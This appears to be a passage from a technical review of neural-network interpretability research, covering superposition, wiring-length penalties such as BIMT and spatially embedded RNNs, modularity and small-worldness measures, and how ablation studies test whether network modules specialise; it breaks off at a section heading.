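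Adler and Shavit also prove that a network that can be set up to perform any of N different tasks needs at least log₂N bits in its parameters, because otherwise two tasks would share the same settings. For example, there are about 2²⁵⁴ ways to rearrange 57 features. Suppose a layer links 19 neurons to 19 others, with fixed biases and weights of 0 or 1, and may use only a tenth of its connections. It has only about 2¹⁶⁵ possible wirings, so it can't perform most of the rearrangements, whatever method it uses.

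Adler and Shavit find that a layer of n neurons can generally compute at most on the order of n²/log n features, although it can represent exponentially many. They conclude that engineers can sparsify a model only so far without reducing what it can do. But Shi and colleagues point out that this limit applies to an architecture that must be able to perform every task in a family. A network that has to do only one task, like every BIMT network, may need far fewer connections.

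These results suggest that sparse wiring interferes more with passing superposed features between layers than with storing them in one layer. They don't rule out passing such features through sparse wiring, since Adler and Shavit and Hänni and colleagues show that dense products work but don't show that sparse weights would fail. Training may not settle on sparse wiring even when it is possible in principle. *Compressed Computation* (2025) reports dense circuits in a toy model of the task with all pairs of features, where the inputs are unpacked.

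Hänni and colleagues also prove that a wide enough layer with purely random weights lets an observer read off every AND from its activity. Finding a feature this way doesn't show that the network uses it. A penalty on the weights should leave fewer of these accidental features, because it shrinks every weight that doesn't help with the task.

### A hundred functions on fifty neurons

Proofs of this kind show that suitable weights exist but not that training finds them. Braun and colleagues (2025) seemed to have found a case where training did find them. Their toy model had 100 inputs and 50 hidden neurons, and it appeared to compute the ReLU of every input. A network that handled 50 inputs perfectly and ignored the other 50 would have an average loss of 0.083 per input. The trained network had a lower loss than this whenever few inputs were active at once.

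Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, trace the advantage to a side route. The inputs also bypass the hidden neurons, and on the way they pass through a random embedding in which their directions overlap slightly. A little of each input therefore leaks into the outputs of the others. Mathematically, this is the same as training the 50 neurons on a different target:

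y = ReLU(x) + Mx

M is a table of small numbers that mixes the inputs. When Bhagat and colleagues set M to zero, the network did no better than one that ignored half of its inputs. When they took a network trained with mixing and continued training it without mixing, the advantage immediately disappeared. With random mixing, the loss fell as they increased the standard deviation of the entries in M to about 0.03, then rose as they increased it further.

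There is strong but incomplete evidence that the network did not compute in superposition. Bhagat and colleagues couldn't fully explain how the trained network works, and Shi and colleagues note that the curves come from single training runs. The network's weights were sparse and several neurons together represented each input, so someone who looked only at the weights and the loss could easily have taken this for superposed computation.

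A later experiment comes closer to a real example. According to Shi and colleagues, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) removed the side route and trained on the clean target. The network again served only half the features when the loss was squared error, but it served all of them about equally well when the loss was the fourth power of the error. Each feature then used 5 to 7 of the 50 neurons, and each neuron served 10 to 12 features. When the researchers moved one feature's pattern of activity onto another feature's neurons, the strongest output switched to the other feature in every pair they tried.

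This trained code closely resembles the triple system. It has between 10 and 14 per cent of the possible connections, and the triple system has 16 per cent. The choice of loss matters because a higher power penalises one large error more heavily relative to several small ones. Suppose a network can have either an error of 1 on one feature and none on another, or an error of 0.8 on both. Squared error gives a loss of 1 for the first option and 1.28 for the second, so it favours dropping a feature. The fourth power gives 1 and 0.82, so it favours keeping both. If the same holds for networks with a wiring-length penalty, those trained on squared error, the usual loss for fitting formulas, may tend to drop features instead of superposing them.

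### Fifty-nine numbers on seven neurons

Whether the BIMT network for modular addition has superposition depends on what we count as a feature. The seven embedding neurons of its three trees have to distinguish 59 numbers. If each number is a feature, the network holds more than eight features per neuron and is clearly in superposition. Only one number can occupy each place in the sum at a time, so these features never occur together, which makes it easiest for them to share neurons. When the numbers lie on a ring, a threshold can even single out each one, because no point on a circle lies inside the polygon formed by the others.

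If the features are instead the coordinates of a number on its rings, the network has no need for superposition, because each of the two flat rings has two coordinates and two neurons. The penalty fits this reading well, since it lined the rings up with individual neurons. Both descriptions fit the weights and every answer the network gives, but they lead a researcher to expect different things inside it. No single neuron stands for the number 17, but a plot of the right pair of neurons shows all 59 numbers at once.

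## What do single units encode in spatially embedded recurrent networks?

In the BIMT network for modular addition, the rings lined up with individual neurons, so plotting the right pair of neurons showed what they encoded. Spatially embedded recurrent networks (seRNNs) are harder to read unit by unit. *Spatially embedded recurrent neural networks reveal widespread links* reports that seRNNs develop modular wiring in which units with similar functions sit near each other, but that these units use a mixed-selective code, meaning single units respond to combinations of task variables.

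### A thousand networks and one small decision

The study compared 1,000 seRNNs with 1,000 networks trained with the L1 penalty alone. Each network had 100 ReLU units on a 5 × 5 × 4 grid, but only the seRNN penalty depends on their positions.

The task is a single step of navigation on a 3 × 3 board. The network sees a goal in one of the four corners for 20 time steps, waits 10 steps without it, and then sees two possible directions for 20 steps. It has to choose the direction that leads closer to the goal. If the goal is at the top right and the options are right and down, the network should choose right. Random guessing is correct 25 per cent of the time among all four directions and 50 per cent between the two options.

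In the version that *Harnessing cortical geometry, wiring, and function as inductive biases* describes, the input has only eight channels, four for the corners and four for the directions. If exactly one of the two options always leads closer to the goal, there are only 16 kinds of trial.

### Scoring how modular a network is

The researchers measured the wiring with two statistics. The first is Q, the modularity score that also appeared in the BIMT results. To calculate it, one divides the units into groups and adds up this quantity over the groups:

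(links inside the group / all links) − (link ends in the group / all link ends)²

The second term is the share of links that would fall inside the group by chance. If the six units from the earlier example form two separate triangles, each group has half the links and half the link ends, so Q is 2 × (0.5 − 0.25) = 0.5. Adding a link between the triangles lowers Q to 0.36. If the six units form a single ring, the best possible grouping gives only 0.17. In a weighted network, connection strengths replace link counts.

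Q is the score of the best grouping a search algorithm finds. Even a random network usually scores above zero, because the search finds groups that are more densely connected by chance. A value of Q therefore means little without a comparison group, which the L1 networks provide.

The second statistic, small-worldness, is high when a network has tight local clusters but any unit can still reach any other in a few steps:

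small-worldness = (C / C of random networks) / (L / L of random networks)

C is the clustering coefficient, which measures how often two neighbours of a unit are linked to each other. L is the average number of steps on the shortest route between two units. If a network has three times the clustering of a random one and routes that are 10 per cent longer, its small-worldness is 3 / 1.1, or about 2.7. Researchers usually call a network small-world when its small-worldness is above 1.

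According to Sheeran and colleagues, the seRNNs became more modular than the networks trained with L1 alone, but a difference between averages still leaves room for overlap. For example, if modularity (Q) followed a bell curve with the same spread in both groups, and the seRNNs' average were one standard deviation higher, a randomly chosen seRNN would be more modular than a randomly chosen L1 network about 76 per cent of the time. With a gap of half a standard deviation, the figure would be 64 per cent.

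Like the penalties, both statistics come from the wiring alone, so they can't show what any unit responds to.

### Four dots with two jobs each

Mixed selectivity is easier to follow in a network small enough to build by hand. A network with four working units, called up, down, left and right, can solve the navigation task. Each unit receives input with a weight of 1 from the two corners in its direction, and with a weight of 2 from its own direction when that is on offer. It also connects to itself with a weight of 1, so it keeps its accumulated activity. After 20 steps of seeing a goal at the top, the up unit has an activity of 20. It holds this value through the delay and gains another 40 if up is then on offer. The network chooses the direction whose unit is most active at the end.

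| Direction | Final activity of its unit |
|---|---|
| On offer and leads to the goal | 60 |
| On offer but leads away | 40 |
| Leads to the goal but not on offer | 20 |
| Neither | 0 |

Exactly one direction reaches 60 in each trial, so the network is always right. The units need no connections to each other, and a unit's connection to itself spans no distance, so the seRNN penalty is zero. The connectivity diagram would show four dots with no lines between them, even though each unit both stores the goal and registers an option.

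A researcher can measure a unit's selectivity by recording its activity in every kind of trial and calculating how much of the variation each variable explains. At the end of a trial, the goal explains 20 per cent of the variation in the up unit's activity, and the option on offer explains 80 per cent. During the delay, however, the goal explains all of the variation, so the unit looks like a pure goal detector.

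The task could also be solved without mixing. Four units could remember which directions lead to the goal, four others could register the options, and the output could add them up. The seRNN penalty for this network is also zero, and the L1 penalty is the same for both networks because each needs four self-connections. So the task and the penalties on the recurrent weights neither require mixed units nor discourage them.

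This makes it hard to attribute the mixing to the wiring cost. At first, random weights make every unit respond to a mixture of all eight inputs. The seRNN penalty doesn't apply to the input weights, so it doesn't undo this mixing. BIMT also penalises the input connections, which may be why its units are often easier to interpret. If an L1 penalty covers only the recurrent weights, as in the follow-up by Sheeran and colleagues, mixed units should be common in L1 networks too.

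The spatial clustering is better evidence that the penalty has an effect. Swapping the grid positions of any two units doesn't change an L1 network's loss, so L1 training doesn't favor placing similar units close together. In a seRNN, a strong connection is penalized less when it is short, so training favors placing units that exchange signals near each other.

Units that encode a mixture of variables can still cluster, because neighbours can share the same mixture. Someone who found that a corner of the grid responded to the goal during the delay might label it the goal area. But if its units were like the four above, removing them would also leave the network unable to detect which options were on offer.

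### Why neuroscientists count mixing as an advantage

*Spatially embedded recurrent neural networks reveal widespread links* calls the mixed-selective code energetically efficient. The study treats the brain as a system that must use resources to grow and maintain its connections while still processing the information it needs. Sharing units is one way to save resources, as in the hand-built network, which does with four units what the unmixed version does with eight.

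Mixing has another advantage when units combine variables nonlinearly, for example by firing only when two conditions are both met. Suppose an output neuron fires when the weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a threshold. With two yes-or-no variables, there are 16 possible rules for when it should fire. If each variable has its own unit, the output neuron can follow all of these rules except XOR ("exactly one is on") and its opposite. Adding a unit that fires only when both variables are on makes all 16 possible.

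The gain grows with the number of variables. Three variables allow 256 rules, and an output connected to three pure units can implement 104 of them. With four more units, one for each pair of variables and one for all three, it can implement all 256. A brain could then learn a new rule by changing only the connections to the output. The units in the hand-built network don't provide this benefit, because they only add their two signals.

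Sharing units also has a drawback, which Marschall, Clark and Litwin-Kumar (2026) analyse mathematically in *A theory of multi-task computation and task selection*. Their model is untrained, and its neurons have no spatial positions. Its weights are constructed as a sum of contributions from many tasks, each of which uses all the neurons.

In one simulation, the first task produces a steady oscillation and the second is a memory with two stable states. Each works when the network has only that task. When the network has both, activity for the second task moves towards one of its two states but then fades to zero, and the memory is lost. This happens because the neurons' responses flatten out as their input grows, so strong activity from the first task makes every neuron less sensitive, including to the signals that maintain the memory. Marschall and colleagues show that this happens even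 in an infinitely large network where the tasks' activity patterns don't overlap, because the tasks still share neurons. With enough tasks, no task dominates and the activity fluctuates in a way they describe as chaotic, though the reviewers asked whether it is. Small changes to the connectivity can select one task and suppress the rest.

The model shows two ways interpreting a network unit by unit could go wrong. A unit's contribution to one task can depend on which other tasks are active, so a label based on recordings during a single task may be wrong when the tasks compete. The lines in a wiring diagram are also ambiguous, because each weight is the sum of all the tasks' contributions. If one task contributes 0.5 and another −0.5, the diagram shows no line.

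The seRNNs in the navigation study learned a single task, so they didn't face this kind of competition.

### When mixing is also superposition

A seRNN can mix variables without superposition. The network has 100 units and its task has eight input channels, so it has enough units that variables don't have to share them.

The hand-built network does have a shortage of units, because it uses only four to represent eight variables in superposition, namely whether each direction leads to the goal and whether it is available. An observer can still recover both variables from one unit, because its possible values of 0, 20, 40 and 60 differ, but moderate noise would make them hard to tell apart.

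Four more units would end the superposition without ending the mixing. Suppose the second up unit gives the goal a weight of 2 and the option a weight of 1, the reverse of the first. Let A be the first unit's final activity and B the second's, and let each variable be 1 or 0:

A = 20 × goal + 40 × option

B = 40 × goal + 20 × option

Then (2B − A)/60 is the goal variable and (2A − B)/60 is the option variable. All eight units mix the two variables, but a researcher who knows which pairs to combine can separate them exactly, as with the rotated features described earlier.

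With mixing alone, a researcher can separate the variables cleanly by finding the right combinations of units, but with superposition, some interference usually remains whatever combination the researcher tries.

### Separating distance from communicability

The original comparison with L1 doesn't show whether distance or communicability had the larger effect. Sheeran and colleagues trained networks with each factor alone and with both. They used the same navigation task, trained 1,000 networks for each penalty while gradually increasing its strength, and reported on those that were more than 90 per cent accurate.

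Their main measure was the entropy of the weights, which is higher when the total weight is spread more evenly across connections. Four connections with equal shares of the total have an entropy of 2 bits. If one connection has 97 per cent and the others have 1 per cent each, the entropy is 0.24 bits. The seRNNs ended training with lower entropy than the L1 networks, so their weight was concentrated in fewer connections. Networks trained with distance alone had the lowest entropy. Distance therefore seems to be the main source of the concentration, and adding communicability spreads the weight out somewhat.

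In seRNNs, entropy fell as modularity rose. L1 networks also became modular, but the modular ones had high entropy. Many arrangements of weights can form modules, and the seRNN penalty leads to a narrow subset of them.

Sheeran and colleagues also trained 100 spiking networks per penalty, whose units communicate in brief pulses as real neurons do. The task was to recognise spoken digits in English and German, 20 classes in all. To be included in the analysis, a network only had to exceed 45 per cent accuracy, where guessing would give 5 per cent. Again, the seRNNs were more modular than the L1 networks. The researchers conclude that the modularity comes from the penalty and not from the particular task. If so, finding modules in a seRNN reveals little about the task it learned.

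They then looked at the eigenvalues of the recurrent weights, which come closer to what the network does. Each eigenvalue has a corresponding pattern of activity across the units, and the recurrent weights simply multiply that pattern by the eigenvalue at each time step. Without new input, and ignoring the activation function, a pattern with an eigenvalue of 0.9 keeps 35 per cent of its strength over a delay of ten steps, while one with an eigenvalue of 0.5 keeps 0.1 per cent. Patterns with complex eigenvalues rotate or oscillate.

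As the penalty became stronger, the seRNNs' eigenvalues became almost entirely real and more varied than those of the L1 networks. They are probably real because the distance between two units is the same in both directions, which encourages equal weights each way, and a symmetric weight matrix has only real eigenvalues. The researchers suggest that these eigenvalues give the network a wider range of timescales. But an eigenvalue describes a pattern across many units, so it doesn't show what any single unit encodes. The researchers mention pure versus mixed selectivity as an open question, which their experiments don't address.

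### Real cortical positions

The units of the original seRNNs sit on an artificial grid. *Harnessing cortical geometry, wiring, and function as inductive biases* uses the measured positions of neurons in the visual cortex of a mouse. The main networks had 312 units, and the researchers trained 20 for each of eleven variants. These variants had no biological data in their starting weights:

| Penalty on the recurrent weights | Accuracy, navigation task | Accuracy, judging noisy evidence |
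|---|---|---|
| L1 | 62.5% | about 50% |
| Distance, artificial grid | 62.8% | about 50% |
| Distance and communicability, artificial grid | 62.4% | about 50% |
| Distance, real positions | 78.7% | about 50% |
| Distance and communicability, real positions | 62.8% | 81.2% |

With these settings, the original seRNN recipe in the third row did no better than L1. It had done much better in earlier work, but here all networks were trained with one fixed penalty strength, which may not suit every variant. Communicability helped on one task and hurt on the other.

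The largest improvement came from the starting weights. The researchers based them on recordings from the mouse, so that units whose counterparts tended to be active together began with stronger connections. With real positions and both penalty factors, accuracy rose to 91.7 per cent on the navigation task and 86.5 per cent on the other. Accuracy was just as good when the researchers shuffled the same starting weights among the pairs of units. The improvement therefore depended on the overall distribution of the weights, not on which units they connected.

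Higher modularity also did not always go with higher accuracy. The most accurate variant on the navigation task, at 98.5 per cent, replaced the communicability factor with a term that matches the distribution of communicability in the mouse. It was much less modular than the variant that scored 91.7 per cent, whose Q was about 0.4 to 0.5. The study evaluated accuracy, loss and wiring properties, but did not test the selectivity of single units.

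*Geometric constraints and cognitive inputs jointly shape emergent brain dynamics and topology* analyses activity across the whole population rather than in single units. The network's 100 units correspond to regions of the left half of the human cortex. Only the 14 visual regions receive the stimulus, and only 27 others drive the response. The network must remember a stimulus with 32 input values and respond when the same one returns among distractors. If the network uses all 32 inputs, some of the 14 visual units must combine several of them.

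The researchers reduced the activity to its main patterns and used Moran's I to test whether neighbouring regions contributed to them similarly. Moran's I is near 0 when neighbours are unrelated and approaches 1 when they are nearly identical. It was 0.18 in the networks with brain geometry and −0.01 in those without it. Neighbouring units in the networks with brain geometry therefore behave somewhat alike, which fits the clustering in the original seRNNs.

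Units can behave alike without encoding the same thing. The researchers also fed unstructured noise into networks with brain geometry, and found that most of the networks' ability to predict human brain scans came from activity that occurred with both the noise and the task. Some of the similarity between neighbours may also exist only because they drive each other, whatever the input. The researchers note that they compared broad summaries of activity, not single units with the firing of neurons.

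### Positions that the network learns

Mészáros, Knight and colleagues (2025), in *Space as Time Through Neuron Position Learning*, come closest to asking what units in different places respond to. In their spiking networks, a signal takes longer to travel between units that are further apart, and training adjusts the units' positions as well as the weights. A network can therefore use a long connection to delay a signal, which makes distance useful even though it is penalised. Mészáros and colleagues expect that if distance were only penalised, all the units would move towards the centre and the spatial structure would disappear.

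The networks had 128 units in a plane and learned to recognise the same spoken digits. The input had 700 channels covering different sound frequencies. The researchers predicted each unit's position from its 700 input weights with high accuracy, especially under a strong distance penalty. This result is less impressive than it sounds unless it also holds for units left out of the fit, because 700 weights can be made to fit 128 positions even if the two are unrelated.

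Their maps are more persuasive. For each input channel, they averaged the positions of the units it connects to, weighted by connection strength. Channels with similar frequencies connected to similar places. When they weighted the positions by the units' activity after each input pulse instead, the averages formed a continuous path across the network, with neighbouring frequencies in neighbouring places. The centre of the network was most involved early in a recording, and the edges became more involved later.

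A frequency map shows which sounds reach a region, but not what its units contribute to recognising a word. Mészáros and colleagues say the roles of the clusters remain unclear, and they don't expect single units to specialise in particular inputs when 700 channels feed 128 units, more than five channels per unit. They think the task may have too little temporal structure for specialised clusters to be useful, and they propose trying tasks with separate subtasks.

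## Does a visible module do one job?

Mészáros and colleagues suspected that their clusters had no clear roles because the task had too few separate parts. A network that learns many tasks at once has more work to divide among its clusters. Liu, Khona and colleagues (2023), in *Growing Brains*, trained such a network with BIMT and found that units with similar roles ended up side by side. This is probably the best evidence that groups visible in a wiring diagram also differ in what they do.

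### Twenty tasks on one sheet of units

The recurrent network has 400 units, arranged in a 20 × 20 grid in a square with sides of length 1. It learns 20 simple tasks inspired by laboratory experiments with rodents and other animals. At each time step it receives 53 numbers, 20 of which are used only to indicate the current task. The tasks share subtasks, so the network could have a separate group of units for each subtask and reuse that group in every task that includes it.

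This version of BIMT applies an L1 penalty to every weight and bias, but the penalty depends on distance only for the recurrent weights. By the end of training, only about 100 of the 400 units still mattered, and they were in the middle of the grid.

To find out what each unit does, the researchers measured how much its activity varies during each task, a quantity called task variance. They normalised these values and clustered units with similar profiles across tasks. For example, a unit that varies a lot in the memory tasks and hardly at all in the others would join other units with that pattern, wherever they sit on the grid.

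They then measured how compact the clusters are in two ways. The first is the share of isolated units, which have no member of their own cluster among their eight neighbours. The second is the average size of a cluster, which must mean the area it covers, because they compared the results with random rearrangements, and those don't change how many units a cluster has.

The comparison used 10,000 random shuffles of the important units. For example, if 100 units fill a 10 × 10 block and belong to ten clusters of ten, a unit away from the edge has a 45 per cent chance of being isolated in a random arrangement. The chance is zero if each cluster has its own compact patch. The BIMT network scored significantly lower than its shuffled versions on both measures. Networks trained with L1 alone, or with no penalty, scored within the range of their own shuffled versions.

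This shows that unit positions in the BIMT network reflect what the units respond to. It doesn't show that the penalty made the clusters more specialised, because a shuffle moves units without changing what they do. The L1 network could have had equally specialised groups whose units were scattered over the grid, and neither measure would have detected them.

The units in a cluster may also not work together. *Growing Brains* acknowledges that a network can solve the 20 tasks using only units that connect to themselves. These connections have no length, and units with no other connections never exchange signals. A cluster of such units would respond alike without working together. The researchers therefore repeated the experiment with 84 harder tasks that require several units to interact, this time with the units arranged in a line. The clusters were again more compact than in the shuffled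 versions.

On the grid, BIMT balanced accuracy and sparsity better than L1 did, but on the line the two methods were about equal, both for the 20 tasks and for the 84.

The clusters on the grid are not isolated from each other either. Connection strength falls quickly with distance but peaks again at about 0.6, or 12 grid steps. If the 100 important units filled a 10 × 10 block, the average distance between two of them would be only 0.33. The researchers think the long connections, which remain despite the penalty, probably link different modules.

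*Growing Brains* reports no experiment that removes a cluster and measures the effect on each task. Earlier work gives some reason to expect that the damage would be limited to related tasks. According to a summary by Tanner, Mansour L. and colleagues (2024) in *Modular boundaries in recurrent neural networks*, Yang and colleagues and Driscoll and colleagues found this when they disabled clusters in recurrent networks trained on many tasks. *Growing Brains* took its clustering method from Yang and colleagues, but their networks had no wiring-length penalty, so the result may not transfer.

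### Two halves with a known division of labour

Béna and Goodman approached the problem from the other side. They fixed the structure themselves and then measured whether specialisation followed. Their network has two recurrent halves, each with dense internal connections, and they chose what fraction p of the possible connections between the halves to allow. Because the halves are equal in size, p determines the modularity score:

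Q = (1 − p) / (2 × (1 + p))

Each half of the network receives its own handwritten digit. The network has to output one of the digits if both are even or both are odd, and the other digit if not. The obvious division of labour is for each half to recognise its own digit and send the other half a single bit indicating whether it is odd or even.

To find out whether the halves had divided the work this way, the researchers used three measures:

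- **Probing:** they froze the trained network and trained a separate small network to name each digit from the activity of one half.
- **Ablation:** they trained a readout on both halves together, then blanked out one half and measured how much worse the readout got at each digit.
- **Correlation:** they kept one digit fixed, varied the other, and checked how similar a half's activity stayed.

Each measure scores how closely a half is tied to a digit, rescaled so that 0 means chance and 1 means perfect. Specialisation is the difference between the scores for the two digits. Suppose a probe of one half correctly identifies that half's own digit 91 per cent of the time and the other digit 55 per cent of the time. With chance at 10 per cent, the rescaled scores are 0.9 and 0.5, so specialisation is 0.4 if the other half has the same scores with the digits swapped.

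All three measures rose sharply only when Q was close to its maximum of 0.5. The earlier version of the study, Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, gives thresholds for halves of 100 neurons. The formula converts them into numbers of connections:

| Q | Connections in each direction, out of 10,000 | Specialisation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | about 1,760 | little or none |
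| 0.40 | about 1,110 | one of three measures begins to rise substantially |
| 0.49 | about 100 | the other two begin to rise |

The network's two halves had hardly divided the work, even though a Q of 0.35 is clearly modular by the usual standards and a drawing would show two dense groups with sparser wiring between them. The task needs only one bit of communication between the halves, but they were still entangled when a thousand connections joined them.

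The early study also found a problem with probes. When the researchers retrained the readout of a half whose recurrent weights were random, it recognised digits very well. The half's activity still contained most of the information in the image, and the readout learned to identify the digit from it. The researchers therefore passed each half's output through five neurons before probing it. Without a precaution like this, probing can make a network that has learned nothing appear to contain a "digit module".

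### When specialisation does appear

In the 2025 paper, Béna and Goodman systematically varied the conditions and found that specialisation depended on the task, the resources and the way signals enter and leave the network.

Modules specialise only when the subtasks are separable. When the researchers made the two digits more likely to be equal, specialisation disappeared, because knowing one digit revealed much about the other. Specialisation became stronger when the two halves received letters drawn from different sets.

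The halves specialise only when resources are tight, and which resource matters depends on the inputs. If each half sees only its own digit, specialisation depends on the number of connections between the halves. If both halves see both digits, it depends on the number of neurons in each half, and the halves specialise only when neither is large enough to recognise both digits on its own.

This partly supports wiring-length penalties. A distance penalty discourages connections between distant groups, and limiting those connections is what matters when the groups have separate inputs. That may be why BIMT works so well on formulas whose parts use different variables. In *Growing Brains*, however, any unit can receive any input without a distance penalty, so the number of units should matter more. Neither the distance penalty nor L1 directly penalizes the number of units, although L1 leaves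 many of them idle. The network shrank from 400 useful units to about 100, but nobody checked whether 100 was few enough to force a division of labour.

Béna and Goodman also doubt that penalising connections is enough by itself to produce specialisation. They point out that the original seRNN study added communicability and the original BIMT study added neuron swaps, and they regard it as an open question whether simple physical penalties alone would be enough.

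Even where specialisation appeared, it changed over time. The networks run for two to five time steps. With a high-bandwidth connection, specialisation collapsed as soon as the halves began to communicate. With noisy images, it kept falling as they exchanged more information. In another experiment, the digits appeared at random times. While only one digit was visible, both halves specialised in it, including the half that would later handle the other digit. A connectivity diagram stays the same throughout, so it can't show when a group has a particular job.

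The study has limits that favour the other side. Béna and Goodman accept that their small networks and simple tasks may themselves prevent specialisation. They also measured only the two halves they had built. When each half had its own output, one half often made all the decisions while the other supplied context. This is arguably a division of labour, but it scored low on their measures of specialisation because the deciding half needed information about both digits.

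### Groups that engineers choose in advance

If structure alone isn't enough, engineers could try pushing it further. Golechha, Cope and Schoots (2024), in *Training Neural Networks for Modularity aids Interpretability*, proposed a training term that discourages connections between groups of neurons, and Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*, developed the idea. They divide a layer into equal groups before training and reward the network for a high clusterability, defined as

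(sum of squared weights inside groups) / (sum of all squared weights)

The neurons have no positions, so only the boundary between groups matters. With k equal groups and no structure, clusterability is 1/k. In ordinary trained networks, a clustering algorithm's best split into two groups reached only about 0.6, compared with 0.5 for a random split. With the extra term, a small transformer solved modular addition completely, and all its components became fully clusterable.

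To test whether the groups had separate jobs, the researchers trained a network to classify photographs into ten categories. They switched off one group at a time to see whether it was necessary, then switched off all the others to see whether it was sufficient. One group was both necessary and sufficient for recognising deer, and another for trucks. They also repeatedly removed connections that a category didn't need. In a network trained without the term, the circuits that remained had on average 61 per cent more parameters.

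Although these results look encouraging for reading wiring diagrams, clusterability doesn't require groups to do different jobs. Four copies of the same classifier side by side, each contributing a quarter of the answer, would have a perfect clusterability of 1 because no weight crosses between them. A wiring-length penalty is better at discouraging this duplication because it also penalizes weights inside a group. With one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, four quarter-strength copies have twice the L1 penalty of a single full-strength classifier.

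Later work disputes that the groups specialise. Rossigneux and Haroun (2026), in *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, cite the clusterability study under a later title, *Studying cross-cluster modularity in neural networks*. They say it found that the groups don't reliably become more specialised than those in ordinary networks. They also say that enforcing clusterability lowers accuracy and fails to give modules meaningful roles.

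Their alternative is to make the groups compete. For each image, the network keeps only the most active of four groups in a layer and sets the others to zero. An additional training term rewards a clear winner for each image and an even spread of winners across images. The researchers trained this network, a clustered one and an ordinary one on photographs from 100 categories. They then used mutual information to measure how much an image's category reveals about which group is most active. Mutual information is 0 if the category reveals nothing, and about 1.39 if it fully determines the group and all four groups win equally often. It was 0.04 for the ordinary network, 0.05 for the clustered one and 0.65 for the one with competition.

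This comparison favours the paper's method, because the training term rewards one group being clearly the most active for each image, and a clustered network has no reason to use only one group at a time. Suppose one group in a clustered network detects fur, another detects wheels, and a third is always the most active. The mutual information would be zero even though two of the groups have clear jobs.

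The ablation results are also less one-sided than their claim. Rossigneux and Haroun assigned each category to the group that was most often the most active for it. They then removed each group and compared the loss of accuracy on its own categories with the loss on all the others, in percentage points:

| Layer | Training | Loss on own categories | Loss on other categories | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
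| Second | Ordinary | 32.2 | 21.6 | 10.6 |
| Second | Clustered | 37.4 | 15.5 | 21.9 |
| Second | Competition | 22.4 | 11.4 | 11.0 |
| Third | Ordinary | 19.9 | 13.1 | 6.8 |
| Third | Clustered | 24.5 | 10.6 | 13.9 |
| Third | Competition | 27.3 | 9.2 | 18.1 |

In the second layer, clustering produced about twice the difference that competition did, and in the third layer, about twice the difference found in an ordinary network. The researchers object that the clustered network's groups are very uneven. One group in its third layer owned 86 of the 100 categories, so it hardly counts as a specialist. Still, the figures don't support the claim that clusterability gives groups no roles. Clustering doesn't appear to have reduced accuracy much. The clustered network averaged 57.7 per cent on these photographs, compared with 58.8 for the ordinary network and 57.8 for the one with competition. The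 ablation figures come from a single training run of each network, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

The rows for the ordinary network are the most useful for interpreting an ablation. Its groups are just four consecutive blocks of neurons, and nothing in training encouraged them to specialise. Removing a block still hurt its "own" categories by about 7 to 11 points more than the others. This happens because the researchers assigned each category to the block that was most active for it, and removing the most active part usually does the most harm. Golechha and colleagues' deer and truck groups need the same comparison with an ordinary network before they can count as evidence that the training produced specialists.

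### What an ablation must show

Liu and colleagues presented BIMT's visible modules as a complement to interventions, and deciding whether a visible group does one job requires an intervention. If removing the group damages performance, the experiment must still rule out several simpler explanations.

One is that some tasks are more fragile than others. Suppose removing almost any tenth of a network reduces accuracy on a hard task from 80 to 50 per cent, and on an easy task from 99 to 97. Whichever group the researcher removes will then look like the module for the hard task. Neuroscientists guard against this with a double dissociation, in which damage to one region impairs one function and spares another, and damage to a second region does the reverse. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (Saha, Bergen and Khosla, 2026) uses this as its test of functional modularity.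 None of the networks in the table passes a strict version, because removing a group always reduced accuracy on the other categories too, by an average of at least nine points in each row.

Removing a group might also do no more damage than removing any other part of the same size. The researcher therefore needs to remove random groups of equal size for comparison, and to repeat the procedure on a network trained without the penalty. It is also safer to define the groups before looking at the damage and to measure the damage on new data.

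If two groups can each do the same job, removing either one alone changes nothing, and a researcher might conclude that neither is involved. Béna and Goodman warn that single removals can mislead, even in studies of double dissociation. It helps to remove groups in combination, as Liu and colleagues did with the three trees in modular addition. All three trees contributed to the same answers, so they form one functional module for adding two numbers. To call them three modules, a researcher would have to define narrower jobs, such as scoring the answers on one ring, and test each one separately.

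If a group can change its role as information arrives, the researcher should also remove it at different stages of a trial and record the type of trial. Tanner and colleagues did the latter in a network that decides which of two noisy signals is stronger. They cut a group's outgoing connections and measured accuracy separately for trials where the first signal was stronger and trials where the second was.

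A group should count as a functional module if removing it damages a stated job much more than removing comparable groups does and largely spares the other jobs, and if some other group shows the opposite pattern. Keeping only the group and removing everything else is a useful further test, but a module can fail it because it may depend on signals from elsewhere.

### Modules that no group of units shows

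A network can fail this test for every group of units and still have separate functional parts. Saha and colleagues trained recurrent networks on 11 tasks and looked for a division between responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus and judging which of two stimuli is stronger, two tasks that need different computations. When they removed groups of units from networks with the tanh activation function, their index of double dissociation was 0.00, because the damage to the wrong task cancelled out any selective effect. Searching for a better choice of units raised the index only to 0.08.

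They then looked for combinations of units that would separate the two tasks, because rotating a representation can separate two features that every neuron mixes. They trained a transformation so that one set of combined signals was enough for the first task and another set was enough for the second. They then removed one set at every time step, translated the activity back to the original units and measured accuracy on both tasks. The index rose to 0.37 with a pure rotation and to 0.47 with a more flexible transformation.

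In networks with the activation function softplus, a smooth version of ReLU, groups of units already gave an index of 0.59. The level at which modules appear therefore depends on details such as the activation function. The networks in Béna and Goodman's 2021 study also used tanh, so the halves may have looked entangled while the work on each digit occupied its own combination of units, spread across both halves. A wiring diagram can't show such a module, because its lines connect individual units.

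Wiring-length penalties may help align separate functions with separate units, because a rotation that spreads each signal over many units usually needs more non-zero weights, which raises the L1 part of the penalty. The rings in modular addition did line up this way. The *Growing Brains* networks could be used to test whether this also happens when a network learns many tasks. A researcher would remove each cluster in turn, record accuracy on all 20 tasks, and do the same with the scattered clusters of the L1 network. If both sets of clusters were equally specialized, the distance penalty would have made existing modules visible without changing how the network divides its work. If only the BIMT clusters were specialized, the penalty would have changed the computation as well as the layout.

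## Are these networks measurably easier to interpret?

If a wiring-length penalty changes how a network divides its work, a program should more easily find the parts that do a given job. Jatin Nainani tested this for BIMT in *Evaluating Brain-Inspired Modular Training in Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (January 2024). He trained networks to recognise handwritten digits and had a program search them for circuits, so the result didn't depend on anyone judging a drawing by eye.

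### Searching for a circle detector

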